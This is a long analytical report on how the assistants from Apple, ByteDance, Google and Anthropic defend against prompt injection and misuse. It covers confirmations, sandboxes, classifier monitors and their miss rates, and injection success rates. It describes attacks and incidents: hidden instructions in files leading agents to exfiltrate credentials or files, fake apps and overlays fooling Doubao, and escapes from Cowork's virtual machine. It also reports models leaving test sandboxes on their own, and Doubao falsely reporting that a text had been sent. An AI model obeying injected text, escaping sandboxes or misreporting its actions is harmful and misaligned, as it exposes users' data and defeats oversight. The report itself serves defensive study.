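Developers can also use historyTransform for spotlighting, which means putting markers around untrusted text to tell the model that it comes from outside. Loose Leaf would mark everything it retrieves from the public feed. The model may then be less likely to follow instructions in a post, but Apple acknowledges that an attacker could write an injection that cancels the markers' effect.

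Apple recommends deterministic checks as the baseline, because their guarantees are "easier to audit and reason about", and adds spotlighting on top. A developer can read the onToolCall code and verify that the tea order never goes out without a confirmation. She has to test a spotlighting marker against many attacks to find out how well it works, and the result may change with the next model. Apple still suggests markers because some models may follow them better than others.

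These checks are "deterministic" only in the sense that they always run. A confirmation always stops the tool until the user answers, but the user may answer wrongly. Redaction always removes the data that the developer's code recognises as sensitive, but that code can miss some sensitive data.

Apple calls indirect prompt injection an active research area and says the best approach for now is to understand an app's exposure and reduce it.

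### How Siri collects a user's data

Siri often needs information from several apps to answer one question, so part of the system must have broad access. Apple's engineers described that part in the *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026). The details here come from an unofficial, machine-generated transcript, which may contain errors.

According to that transcript, a restricted background process collects the user's data for a request. Sandboxing and entitlements, which are permissions attached to a program, prevent other processes from doing the same. If the request is too large for the device, this process sends the data to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for larger models. If those servers need more information partway through, the device can ask the user for permission to use data that Siri hadn't accessed before. When Siri passes data to another company's app, it is supposed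 to send only what the request requires.

The engineers also said that the servers use the data only for the request and then delete it, and that outside researchers can run the server software to check such claims. These measures protect the user from Apple and from anyone who breaks into the servers. They don't stop the model from misusing the data during a request, because it has to read the data to answer.

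According to the same transcript, Private Cloud Compute defends against malformed files by decoding images on separate machines, with additional sandboxing around the decoding processes. This adds some delay.

Users can export a report of the requests their iPhone has sent to Private Cloud Compute, as SlashGear's *How Much Of Your Personal Data* explains, but this isn't a record of the actions Siri has taken. In a forum thread, *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, a developer asked whether such a record exists and what happens when a task fails halfway. An Apple engineer referred the developer to another forum without answering.

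### What shipped, and what outsiders have found

Apple announced in March 2025 that its more personal Siri would take longer than expected. Willison wrote in *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* that he had a hunch prompt injection was the reason. Apple did not say so in its statement.

Siri AI arrived in September 2026 with iOS 27. According to SlashGear, it is a beta with a waitlist and requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer. In the Electronic Frontier Foundation guide *How to Limit What Apple’s New Siri AI Can Access*, Klosowski (2026) finds it far more powerful than the old Siri but notes that this power requires deeper access to the user's data.

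In the European Union, Apple planned to offer Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. It says regulators read the law as requiring Apple to give rival assistants direct access to private data and control of other apps. Apple proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let rivals safely use the same features as Siri, and says the European Commission rejected the plan. This is Apple's side of a commercial dispute, but it raises a real security question, because Siri's confirmations protect the user only if other assistants can't reach the same apps without them.

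No outside researcher appears to have published a test of the iOS 27 confirmation system. The nearest evidence concerns the on-device model in an earlier release. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket* reports that researchers got past both the model's own safeguards and the filters they believe Apple places around it. They succeeded with 76 of 100 random prompts. They told Apple in October 2025, and Apple strengthened its defences in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The researchers had seen no sign of real attackers using the method.

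That is a high success rate, but the test covered only filters and safeguards that try to recognise bad text, not confirmations or unlocking rules, which don't depend on recognising it. If anything, the result supports Apple's decision to treat defences inside the model as secondary.

Checks on tool calls don't cover data that leaves an app by another route. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* recounts EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email contained hidden instructions, and private data later left through an image that the software loaded automatically. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have exploited it. If an app built with Apple's framework loaded images from the model's answers in the same way, onToolCall wouldn't run, because the model wouldn't have called a tool. The app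 would need a separate rule about what it may load.

### A narrower assistant and the invoices

The list of declared actions gives an attacker fewer ways to run malicious code. Hidden text in an invoice can't make Siri run a harmful script unless some available action runs scripts, and Apple decides which schemas exist. Coding agents in Xcode, Apple's tool for developers, need more freedom. According to Apple's summary of the privacy and security lab, Xcode limits them with a list of approved tools and permission prompts. Apple also advises developers there not to trust the agents' actions blindly.

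This approach limits what Siri can do, and developers aren't always sure where the limits are. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a developer complains that Apple's documentation on custom actions is ambiguous and sometimes contradictory. The ambiguity is partly a security problem because the automatic protections come with the schemas.

A schema's risk information describes what an action of that kind should do, but the app's code may do something else. If a developer adopts a low-risk schema for an action that also uploads the user's data, Siri may not ask about it.

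The rest depends on the user. If the hidden text in the invoice example makes Siri prepare a second message containing her private letters, the confirmation for that message surprises her, and she has a good chance of stopping it. If the text only replaces the accountant's address, she sees a confirmation she expected and may approve it without reading the address. If the text changes the total, the confirmation shows the right recipient and a plausible number, and she has to add up the invoices herself to notice the error.

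## Phone assistants that operate other apps: Doubao and Gemini on Android

Siri can act in an app only through the actions its developer has declared. Other phone assistants can use apps without such declarations, because they read an app's screen and tap it as the user would. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built its Doubao Mobile Assistant this way, and in 2026 Google gave Gemini the same ability on some Android phones. To operate other apps like this, an assistant has to get around the barrier that phones put between apps.

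### How a phone separates its apps

Unlike a desktop system, Android gives each app a separate account, so the kernel's file checks stop one app from opening another's private files, such as a game opening a banking app's. Apps exchange data through channels that the system controls. Developers also sign their apps with a cryptographic key, which lets the system tell a genuine update from a forgery.

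Similar rules stop an ordinary app from reading another app's windows or sending touches to them. An app can also block screenshots of a window by setting FLAG_SECURE on it. A banking app's developers can therefore usually assume that a tap on "Pay" comes from a person looking at the app's window.

An assistant that operates apps through the screen breaks this assumption by design. To order groceries, it has to read the grocery app's window and send touches to it, which the system forbids other apps to do. *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways for an assistant to get this access. It can use debugging tools, or accessibility services meant for programs such as screen readers for blind people. Or the phone's manufacturer can build it into the system with special permissions, as with Doubao.

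### What Doubao may do

*Turing Test on Screen* (2026) describes Doubao as a system-level agent on the Nubia M153 phone. A user can ask it to open WeChat, a messaging app, and tell his wife he'll be home in 20 minutes.

Zou and colleagues examined the permissions of its components. One can draw over other apps and read shared storage, and another can record audio, read system settings and list the installed apps. The component that operates apps can read the screen, inject touches, and switch or close running tasks. It opens the target app on a virtual display, a screen that exists only in memory, while the user keeps using the real one.

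The researchers call this set of permissions "God Mode". The grocery app still runs in its own sandbox and its files stay private, but the assistant can see and do almost anything in the app that the user can. An attacker who took over the assistant would not need to break into each app separately.

In the researchers' test, FLAG_SECURE stopped Doubao from taking a screenshot of a protected page, even though Doubao has a permission for capturing protected video output. The flag also prevents an assistant from helping with a protected page, because the assistant can't see it.

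### Four missing guarantees

Zou and colleagues tested Doubao from the outside, without its source code. They chose it because it was capable and closely tied to the operating system, and they stress that it isn't uniquely insecure. Most of their findings are single demonstrations, each of which shows that a guarantee is missing but not how often its absence would cause harm.

Doubao can't reliably identify apps. Android identifies an app by its account and signature, but Doubao relied on the icon, visible text and registered name, all of which another developer can imitate. When the researchers installed fake versions of WeChat and Gmail, Doubao opened them. Isolation still kept the fake apps from accessing the real apps' files, but it doesn't protect a private message that the assistant types into the wrong app. Genuine apps also can't verify that a touch comes from an authorised assistant,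 so they have to either block all automated touches or risk accepting some from malware.

An assistant working from screenshots cannot reliably tell which app produced what it sees. Android keeps track of which program owns each window, but a screenshot doesn't include that information. In one test, the user had installed an app with permission to draw over other apps and use accessibility services. Doubao mistook a false notice from that app for part of Gmail and tapped it. The notice appeared only on the virtual display, so a user looking at the phone would not have seen it. In another test, the user asked Doubao to check a recent email, and it followed a link in the message without checking the address. When the link failed to open, Doubao copied the address into a browser and tried again.

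App sandboxes keep a web page and an address book apart, but Doubao puts text from both into one model input together with the user's request. The researchers also warn that agents often store long-term notes without checking their integrity, so a false note about which bank the user prefers could affect later tasks, much like the timer label in Apple's example.

Doubao's permissions are not limited to the current task. When asked to summarise a page, it can still press any button and visit any web address. In one test, the user asked it to forward a recently received message that contained sensitive information, such as a verification code. Doubao sent it to another contact without a warning. This is another example of the confused deputy problem, since Doubao had permission for every step.

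ByteDance has responded mainly by restricting what Doubao will do. Doubao refused to delete email or transfer money, and ByteDance reduced the set of apps it works with, excluding some banking and messaging apps. These limits protect users, but they also remove some of the tasks people would want an assistant for.

### Aura: agents that speak for their apps

Zou and colleagues propose a replacement called Aura, in which apps and the assistant exchange structured requests instead of screen images. A central System Agent interprets the user's request and plans the steps. Each app has its own App Agent, which carries out steps inside that app's sandbox. An Agent Kernel checks every message between the agents.

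An App Agent needs an identity card before it may speak for an app. A registry run by phone makers and other interested parties checks the developer and signs the card:

*C* = Sign_registry(*D* ∥ *K* ∥ *S*_max)

Here *D* identifies the combination of developer, app and user, and *K* is the agent's public key. *S*_max lists all the permissions and network addresses the agent may ever request, and ∥ means the items are joined before signing. The phone keeps the matching private key in protected hardware, and the Agent Kernel lets only the app with the right Android account and signature use it. A fake WeChat app with a copied icon therefore could not use WeChat's key.

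Each App Agent receives only the information it needs for its step. Some are simple tools, such as a calculator that stores nothing between calls. Others run their own model within the permissions the user gave the app. An assistant that takes screenshots may capture a private message that appears while it books a ticket, but a booking agent can't leak notifications because it has no access to them.

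The System Agent can't operate other apps directly or read the raw data in their sandboxes. This protects the data but creates a problem the researchers call contextual blindness. The System Agent might approve posting a comment without knowing what the comment responds to. Aura leaves the App Agent, and therefore its developer, to judge the context.

The Agent Kernel pauses sensitive operations, such as payments, reading contacts, installing software and sending data over the network. It then makes several checks:

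- The operation must fall within *S*_max. A calculator that requests the user's contacts fails at once.
- If a value comes from outside content, or the agent derived it from such content, the value carries a "tainted" label. The user must approve it before it can go into a sensitive operation.
- A network request must go to an address on the agent's list.
- A separate language model compares the action with the user's request and the steps so far, and either lets it through or asks the user.

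Labelling values by origin, a form of information-flow control, would have helped with Apple's timer label. It helps less with the invoices from the earlier example, because the total comes from documents that strangers sent. The user would have to approve it every time without knowing whether it was correct.

Aura's hardware checks the Agent Kernel when the phone starts, and agents can't run without the kernel. The kernel is therefore designed to meet two of Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor, resistance to tampering and to bypass. It is unlikely to meet the third, being small enough to test completely, because a language model makes some of its decisions. An optional faster mode weakens the protection further. Once an operation of some type has passed the checks, later ones of that type run immediately while the model reviews them in the background, so a message can be sent before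 the model rejects it.

### The evaluation

Zou and colleagues compared a prototype of Aura with two versions of Doubao on 80 tasks from MobileSafetyBench, a benchmark for phone agents. Thirty-five were routine, such as setting an alarm. In the other 45, an agent failed if it carried out a harmful instruction. In ten of these, the instructions were hidden in content that the agent read, and the rest involved private information, offensive material, bias or unethical requests.

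| | Doubao Standard | Doubao Pro | Aura prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks completed | 26 of 35 (74.3%) | 27 of 35 (77.1%) | 33 of 35 (94.3%) |
| Harmful instructions carried out | 19 of 45 (42.2%) | 18 of 45 (40.0%) | 2 of 45 (4.4%) |
| Average time per routine task | 441 seconds | 513 seconds | 69 seconds |

The middle row provides little evidence about prompt injection. Both versions of Doubao resisted all ten hidden instructions, so Aura could at best equal them. Doubao's failures all came from the other 35 tasks, where it carried out the harmful instruction slightly more than half the time. Ten tasks are also too few to establish that Doubao is safe from injection, because it would have some chance of passing them all even if its true failure rate were around a quarter.

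The researchers suspect that ByteDance had patched Doubao only against known attacks. As evidence, they describe a user asking Doubao to fill in the gaps in a memo about making an illegal chemical, which it did. But the user requested that text, so the case shows that Doubao failed to refuse a harmful request, not that it followed a hidden instruction.

In another case, the user asked for a memo to be forwarded, and the memo contained a passcode and a note not to include it in the message. Doubao sent the passcode anyway. Aura's checking model stopped the message because it gave weight to the note, an instruction inside the memo. Giving weight to such instructions is safer when they only forbid something, but an attacker could presumably use a similar note to block messages the user wants to send.

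The checking model also rejected a harmless routine task as risky. Aura failed one other routine task because it called the same function repeatedly until time ran out.

Aura has run only as a prototype on a simulated device, with Google's Gemini 3 Flash as its model and mock functions in place of real apps. The comparison changed the model, the interface and the security checks at once, so it can't show which of them reduced the failures. The times aren't directly comparable either, because a mock function doesn't wait for a restaurant's server. A simulation also can't show whether a registry would keep out dishonest developers or whether companies would build App Agents.

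### Gemini on Android

Google is developing both approaches. In February 2026, *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) announced AppFunctions, which let apps declare functions for assistants, and screen automation for apps without that integration. Screen automation began as a preview on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, for selected food, grocery and ride apps. Google launched it on the Pixel 11 as part of a group of features called Gemini Intelligence. Supported Pixel phones in India, Japan and the United Kingdom now have it too, according to Business Standard's *Google's November Pixel Drop* (2026).

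Like Doubao, Gemini opens the app on a virtual screen on the phone. Google says Gemini can therefore reach only a limited set of apps and not the rest of the device. This separation resembles the sessions that Windows gives to agents, but Gemini works in the user's own apps, where the user is already logged in. 9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits* explains that the decisions about where to scroll, tap and type come from Google's servers. What the app displays must therefore leave the phone in some form. In February, Android Authority's *Gemini gets one step closer to controlling other apps* published text from a test version of the Google app, which said that human reviewers look at screenshots if the user has left an activity setting on.

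Three sources describe the safeguards. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* is a help page for the shipped feature. Google's *Android's Agentic Future* covers both existing and promised protections. *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (Singh, 2026) is a reviewer's account from late November.

| Safeguard | State | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The user starts each task and approves each app | Shipped | Approval covers an app, not a particular action in it |
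| A setting to allow screen automation always, ask every time or never | Shipped, though missing from Singh's phone | Covers the feature as a whole |
| A live view, a way to stop the task and a notification that stays visible | Shipped | Helps only if the user is watching |
| The user takes over for passwords and payments | Shipped | Google warns that unwanted purchases are still possible |
| Confirmation before sending messages or changing details such as an address | Shipped, as something Gemini "aims to" do | No guarantee that Gemini will ask |
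| Switches for individual apps in the phone's settings | Announced for later in 2026 | Would not limit actions within an allowed app |
| A record of which assistants ran and which apps they used in the past 24 hours | Announced as coming soon | Would not list what they did there |
| New defences in Android against prompt injection | In development when announced | Google gave no technical details |

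It is unclear whether any of the announced measures had arrived by the end of November. In the one purchase-related case Singh reports, the measures that had already shipped worked as described. Gemini filled his grocery basket and repeated an old coffee order, then left the payment to him. This was ordinary use, not a security test, because nobody was trying to mislead the assistant.

Google warns that hidden instructions could still lead Gemini to place an order without confirmation, change a delivery address or send messages through an app. It says its safeguards do not guarantee protection and calls monitoring by the user the most important defence, but the feature works in the background so that the user can do something else. Google also holds the user responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases.

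### Checking a tap and checking a function call

Android developers declare functions with AppFunctions much as Apple developers declare App Intents. According to Google's *Overview of AppFunctions*, each function has a name, a description and typed parameters, and Android keeps an index of them. For example, a function that creates a calendar event takes a title and a start time. An assistant needs a special permission to find and run functions in other apps. A function can also use a URI grant to give the assistant temporary access to a single item, such as one photo, whereas a screenshot of the gallery would show every photo on the page.

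When an assistant acts by calling functions, ordinary code can check an action before it happens. For example, if the assistant requests a function that sends a message, the code can read the recipient and compare it with a rule. When the assistant instead requests a tap near the bottom of the screen, the code gets only a position. The tap's effect depends on what the app is displaying, so checking it requires interpreting the screen image.

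Even a correct interpretation of a screenshot can be out of date by the time the assistant acts on it. Zou and colleagues saw Doubao fail at Bluetooth pairing because the list of devices kept changing while the assistant processed a screenshot. A security check on the same screenshot could approve one button, and the assistant could then press another. Results are also harder to verify than with a function call, which can return an error that the harness reads directly. On a phone without a SIM card, both versions of Doubao reported that they had sent a text message, although the screen showed that sending had failed.

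Structured functions don't guarantee that the values passed to them are right. In one of Google's examples, the assistant finds a recipe in an email and adds the ingredients to a shopping list. Whoever wrote the email can influence the list, even though every call has the correct form. Functions can also be too broad. The email function in this example returns all emails that match a search, while Google's *Mitigate prompt injection attacks* advises developers to offer narrow tools, such as one that finds a single contact by name instead of returning the whole address book. It also tells developers to always get the user's explicit approval before a model sends a message or buys something.

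The advantage of screen control is that it can work with more apps. McCullough promises developers that assistants will be able to use their apps with "zero code", and Singh found screen automation less frustrating than the connected third-party apps he tried. AppFunctions require work from developers, and in May 2026 their integration with Gemini was still in a private preview, although a few uses, such as searching Samsung's photo gallery, had shipped.

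Some companies may not want to do that work. Zou and colleagues note that the companies behind large Chinese apps such as WeChat and Taobao resist assistants like Doubao partly because users who never open an app don't see its advertisements or recommendations. Screen control lets an assistant maker operate these apps without the companies' agreement, but the apps then can't check who is acting or offer a safer form of access.

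Under Google's current rule, Gemini uses a direct connection to an app if one exists and operates the screen only if it doesn't. Gemini can therefore handle the same request by calling a function with named parameters in one app and by making a series of taps in another, and the user may not know which method it is using.

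## Claude Code and Claude Cowork: from approval prompts to a virtual machine

Microsoft, Apple and Google explain how they intend to protect the users of their assistants, but they have published little about what has gone wrong. Anthropic has published more about two agents that people install themselves. Claude Code is a coding agent that runs commands on a developer's computer, and Claude Cowork does general office work in folders that the user selects. *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account that Anthropic published in May 2026, describes how the company restricted both agents and which risks it missed. Because Anthropic wrote it, the account covers only failures that the company knew about and was willing to publish.

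Evidence from installed agents also applies to built-in assistants because both do similar work and are sandboxed in similar ways. Claude Code and Cowork read a user's files, run code the model has just written and use online services on the user's behalf. Anthropic confines them with Seatbelt, Bubblewrap and the hypervisors that come with macOS and Windows.

Unlike the maker of a built-in assistant, Anthropic does not control the operating system and has to work with whatever each system permits. For example, Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, warns that the default security policy of Ubuntu 24.04 stops Bubblewrap from setting up its isolation until the user adds an exception. Microsoft or Apple could fix such a problem for its own assistant. However, a built-in assistant may have permissions that no installed program gets, as Doubao does, so a failure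 can do more damage.

### Approval prompts

At launch, Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were developers, who can read a command and judge what it will do. Within weeks, the company saw approval fatigue, in which people who get many prompts pay less attention to each one. Users approved about 93 percent of the prompts.

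Most of what a coding agent asks to do is harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) provides better evidence from a coding study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who weren't told what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

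The testers worked in a prepared environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than they would be at home. That doesn't explain the decline over a session, though, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

By August 2026, users were approving 97 percent of permission prompts in ordinary work, but the same users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting a task. They presumably rejected most of those plans because they wanted the work done differently, not because they saw a danger. Still, people evidently read requests about things that matter to them.

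Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic found that about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program written in Python or a similar language, which comes close to approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. According to the earlier engineering account, experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more often. This approach can work, but only while the user is watching and knows enough to notice a mistake.

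These figures may not apply to Siri and Gemini, which require confirmation for fewer actions, and for actions most people understand. But the figures are evidence against any design that requires the user to approve every step.

### A second model in place of the user

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with automatic checks, described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). A probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before they enter the model's input, and adds a warning if it detects an attempt to redirect the agent. A language model acting as a classifier judges the riskier actions before they run. File reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier.

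The classifier receives only the user's messages and the tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the documents the agent has read, so that instructions hidden in them can't reach the classifier, and the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive but wrong one can't sway the decision. The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where a value came from. In the invoice example, it could detect that the user never asked to send private letters to a stranger, but it couldn't detect a false total because it never receives the invoices.

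In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the cases it missed, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to "clean up the PR", for instance, does not clearly permit overwriting a shared project's history. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action may be worse off with auto mode.

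The classifier did much better than the paid testers, blocking 89 percent of the dangerous commands in that study. These results are compatible because a classifier that misses one harmful action in six, though worse than an attentive expert, is still better than someone who has already clicked through dozens of prompts. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans. In October, the company announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans.

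### The process sandbox

The other way to reduce prompts is to set limits in advance and let the agent work freely within them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced such a sandbox for Claude Code. The operating system lets commands change files only in the project folder and reach the network only through a proxy that allows approved domains.

A sandbox of this kind needs to limit both network and file access. A misled agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could get around the network limit by altering a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its internal use, though this figure doesn't measure how many attacks were stopped.

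As Anthropic documented it in May 2026, the sandbox has several gaps, most of them made for convenience. The user has to switch it on. If it can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without it, unless a setting forbids that. By default, sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, so keeping private data from leaving depends largely on the network limit. The proxy checks the name of the requested site but not the encrypted traffic, so approving a broad domain such as GitHub can let commands send private data out.

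When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can retry it outside the sandbox if the user approves. This brings back approval fatigue at the point where a mistake matters most. Administrators can turn this exception off.

The sandbox also covers only shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files instead follow Claude Code's permission rules, which outside researchers have tested separately. When the agent controls the screen, it works on the user's real desktop.

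### Code that ran before the user agreed

Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three similar flaws in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a project folder could contain settings that made Claude Code run a command at a certain moment. Claude Code read these settings as it started, before the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder, so opening a stranger's project was enough to run the stranger's code.

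No prompt injection was necessary, because ordinary start-up code acted on the settings before the model did anything. NVIDIA warns of a similar weakness involving start-up scripts and extensions outside the sandbox. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making the software wait for the user's consent before reading the project's settings. It advises other developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration as they would a request from the internet.

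An assistant built into an operating system has many more opportunities to act before the user has consented. It may index new files, preview attachments or load a skill as soon as the user logs in, and a consent dialog that appears afterwards does not protect against those actions.

### The user who pastes the attack

In February 2026, during an internal security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to run in Claude Code. The prompt looked like ordinary set-up instructions, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic then ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude stole the credentials in 24 of those runs.

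The result comes from one prompt written by an expert, so it doesn't show how often such tricks succeed in general. But it does show a problem with any defence that compares an action with the user's request, because here the request included the theft. Labelling text by its origin would not help either, unless the system knew that the user had copied the text from an email. Anthropic writes that a human contractor would have followed the same instructions, and that only limits on the environment could have stopped the theft. A network limit could have blocked the transfer regardless of its purpose, and a file limit could have blocked access to the credentials.

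After the test, staff shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal chat, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read that chat. The team added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

### Cowork's virtual machine

Cowork is for people who mostly don't program. Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge a shell command, so it wanted a barrier that didn't depend on their approval. In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside a Linux virtual machine. The only things on the computer it could access were the folder the user had selected and a folder of Claude's settings. The user's credentials stayed outside the virtual machine, in the computer's own password store.

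Claude Code has a process outside the sandbox that decides whether each command runs inside it. Misleading text or a tired user can get that process to make an exception. Cowork's first version had no such process and so no way to grant exceptions, which brought it closer than Claude Code to Anderson's requirement that a check be impossible to bypass.

Users can share a folder with Cowork for reading only, for reading and writing, or for reading and writing without deletion. The last option protects against an agent that deletes too much when cleaning up, though the agent can presumably still overwrite a file's contents. The software must follow any links in a file's path before deciding whether the agent may open it, since a link inside a permitted folder can point outside that folder.

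Anthropic later moved two parts of Cowork out of the virtual machine. One was the agent loop, the part of the harness that calls the model and handles its requests. Previously, Cowork was unusable if the virtual machine failed to start. Now Claude can still answer the user and help find the fault. The other part was the local MCP servers, which are installed on the user's computer. They were hard to audit inside the virtual machine and tended to break when Anthropic updated it. Some had to run outside anyway because they used local programs such as databases.

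Anthropic says that moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine had minimal security impact because the machine still confines the code the agent runs. The machine does still confine scripts and commands, but according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the software outside it also reads and writes files in connected folders and fetches web pages. The application's permission rules, rather than the hypervisor, limit this work. If a malformed file exploits that software, the virtual machine therefore no longer contains the attack. A Windows agent whose harness runs outside its container has the same weakness. The move also created a process on the host that the first version had deliberately lacked.

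Local MCP servers are now treated like any other program the user installs. The virtual machine no longer confines a malicious or faulty server, and companies have to decide which servers to allow.

| | First version | Later local version | Cloud version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer | In a sandbox on Anthropic's servers |
| Commands and code | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine | In the same sandbox |
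| Local MCP servers | In the virtual machine | On the user's computer | Do not run in the cloud sandbox |
| User's files | Selected folder, shared with the machine | Connected folders, under the application's rules | Connected folders, through the desktop app |
| Escape from the sandbox leads to | The user's computer | The user's computer | Anthropic's infrastructure |

### Data that left through an approved address

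Cowork needs to contact Anthropic's servers, so its network filter allowed their address. An outside researcher found that an attacker could exploit this through a file in the user's folder. The file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The filter let the upload through because it was going to an approved address.

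Anthropic had thought of the list of approved addresses as a list of safe destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that address. Approving Anthropic's servers, for example, had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. The same applies to most large services, so a company that lets its assistant reach a file-sharing site also lets it share files with anyone who has an account there.

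Anthropic fixed the fault with a second proxy, which opens the requests and passes on only those that carry the session's own token, so a request with someone else's key fails. The token works rather like Hardy's capability, because the proxy now checks whose authority a request uses as well as where it is going. Anthropic put this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not tell a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, code with full control of the virtual machine could presumably tamper with the proxy.

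The fix covers only one address. It doesn't solve the mail problem from the invoice example, because messages go through the connected mail service, where the virtual machine's limits don't apply.

### What security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each employee's computer for signs of an attack. When their security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that the virtual machine isolating Claude also prevented this software from monitoring what the agent ran inside it. The software could detect only one program, the hypervisor.

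Anthropic lets administrators collect logs of Cowork's activity but admits that reading them afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. Also, if hidden text misleads the agent into sending a document through a service it is allowed to use, the log shows a successful, authorised request like any other. For this reason, Anthropic prefers to inspect tool results before the model receives them, even though this causes some delay.

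An operating-system maker could do better because it controls both the hypervisor and the interfaces that security software uses. It would have to report activity inside the virtual machine without giving the code running there a new way to escape.

### From the user's computer to the cloud

In July 2026, researchers at Accomplish AI reported that an agent could escape Cowork's local virtual machine and reach files on the user's computer. According to Techzine, Anthropic classed the report as "informative" and did not release a specific patch, but noted that the latest version runs in the cloud by default. Existing desktop installations can still run local sessions. On the Pro and Max plans, only tasks that began on the device before 6 October 2026 run locally.

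Capable models have also left test sandboxes on their own initiative. Anthropic has seen Claude do this, and Fadilpašić (2026) notes the same of OpenAI's models in *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot*.

Practical complaints also led to the cloud version, and may have mattered more than security. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an explanation from Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, that users disliked the local virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that their work stopped when they closed the laptop. Microsoft is experimenting with micro-virtual machines to reduce the same overhead while keeping the work on the device.

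In the cloud, each session gets its own sandbox, which Anthropic destroys when the session ends. A proxy outside the sandbox controls all outgoing traffic, and code inside can't reconfigure it. Anthropic also keeps the login tokens for connected services out of the sandbox and calls those services from elsewhere on its servers, so code in the sandbox can't steal the token for the user's mail, for example.

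In return, the user gives up some control, because the agent now uses Anthropic's servers to process any local file it opens. The local version already sent the text the model read to those servers, where the model ran, so the difference is smaller than it sounds. If a built-in assistant's job is to change settings or operate apps on the user's device, it can't move entirely to a server, because some part of it has to stay on the device with the authority to make those changes and operate those apps.

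### How much the model's own resistance adds

In the employee test the model offered no protection, but it does resist most indirect injections. In its May account, Anthropic gives a success rate of roughly 0.1 percent for a single attack on Claude Opus 4.7 in a test by Gray Swan. If attempts were independent, meaning that each had the same chance whatever had happened before, the chance of at least one success in 100 would be:

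1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Anthropic reports 5 to 6 percent after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to earlier results. That is below 9.5 percent, although one would expect adaptation to push the figure above it.

Rounding may account for some of the gap. A true rate of 0.06 percent rounds to 0.1 and would give a 5.8 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. The other likely cause is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. For example, if 75 of 1,000 test scenarios are vulnerable and each attempt on those has a 1 in 75 chance of success, the average success rate across all 1,000 is still 0.1 percent. But 100 attempts on each scenario would produce a success in only about 5.5 percent of them, because attempts on the other 925 never succeed.

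Other published figures follow this pattern. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 5 figures come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published in July 2026. The fourth column shows the result we would expect if attempts were independent.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | If independent | Reported |
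|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan test | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 13 of 40 |
| Opus 5, controlling a screen | 0.54% | 200 | 9 of 14 scenarios | 1 of 14 |

In the last row, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in a single scenario. The attacker's success rate in that scenario was about 7.5 percent, nearly fourteen times the average. A user whose combination of tools and documents is similarly weak could therefore face a much higher risk than the average.

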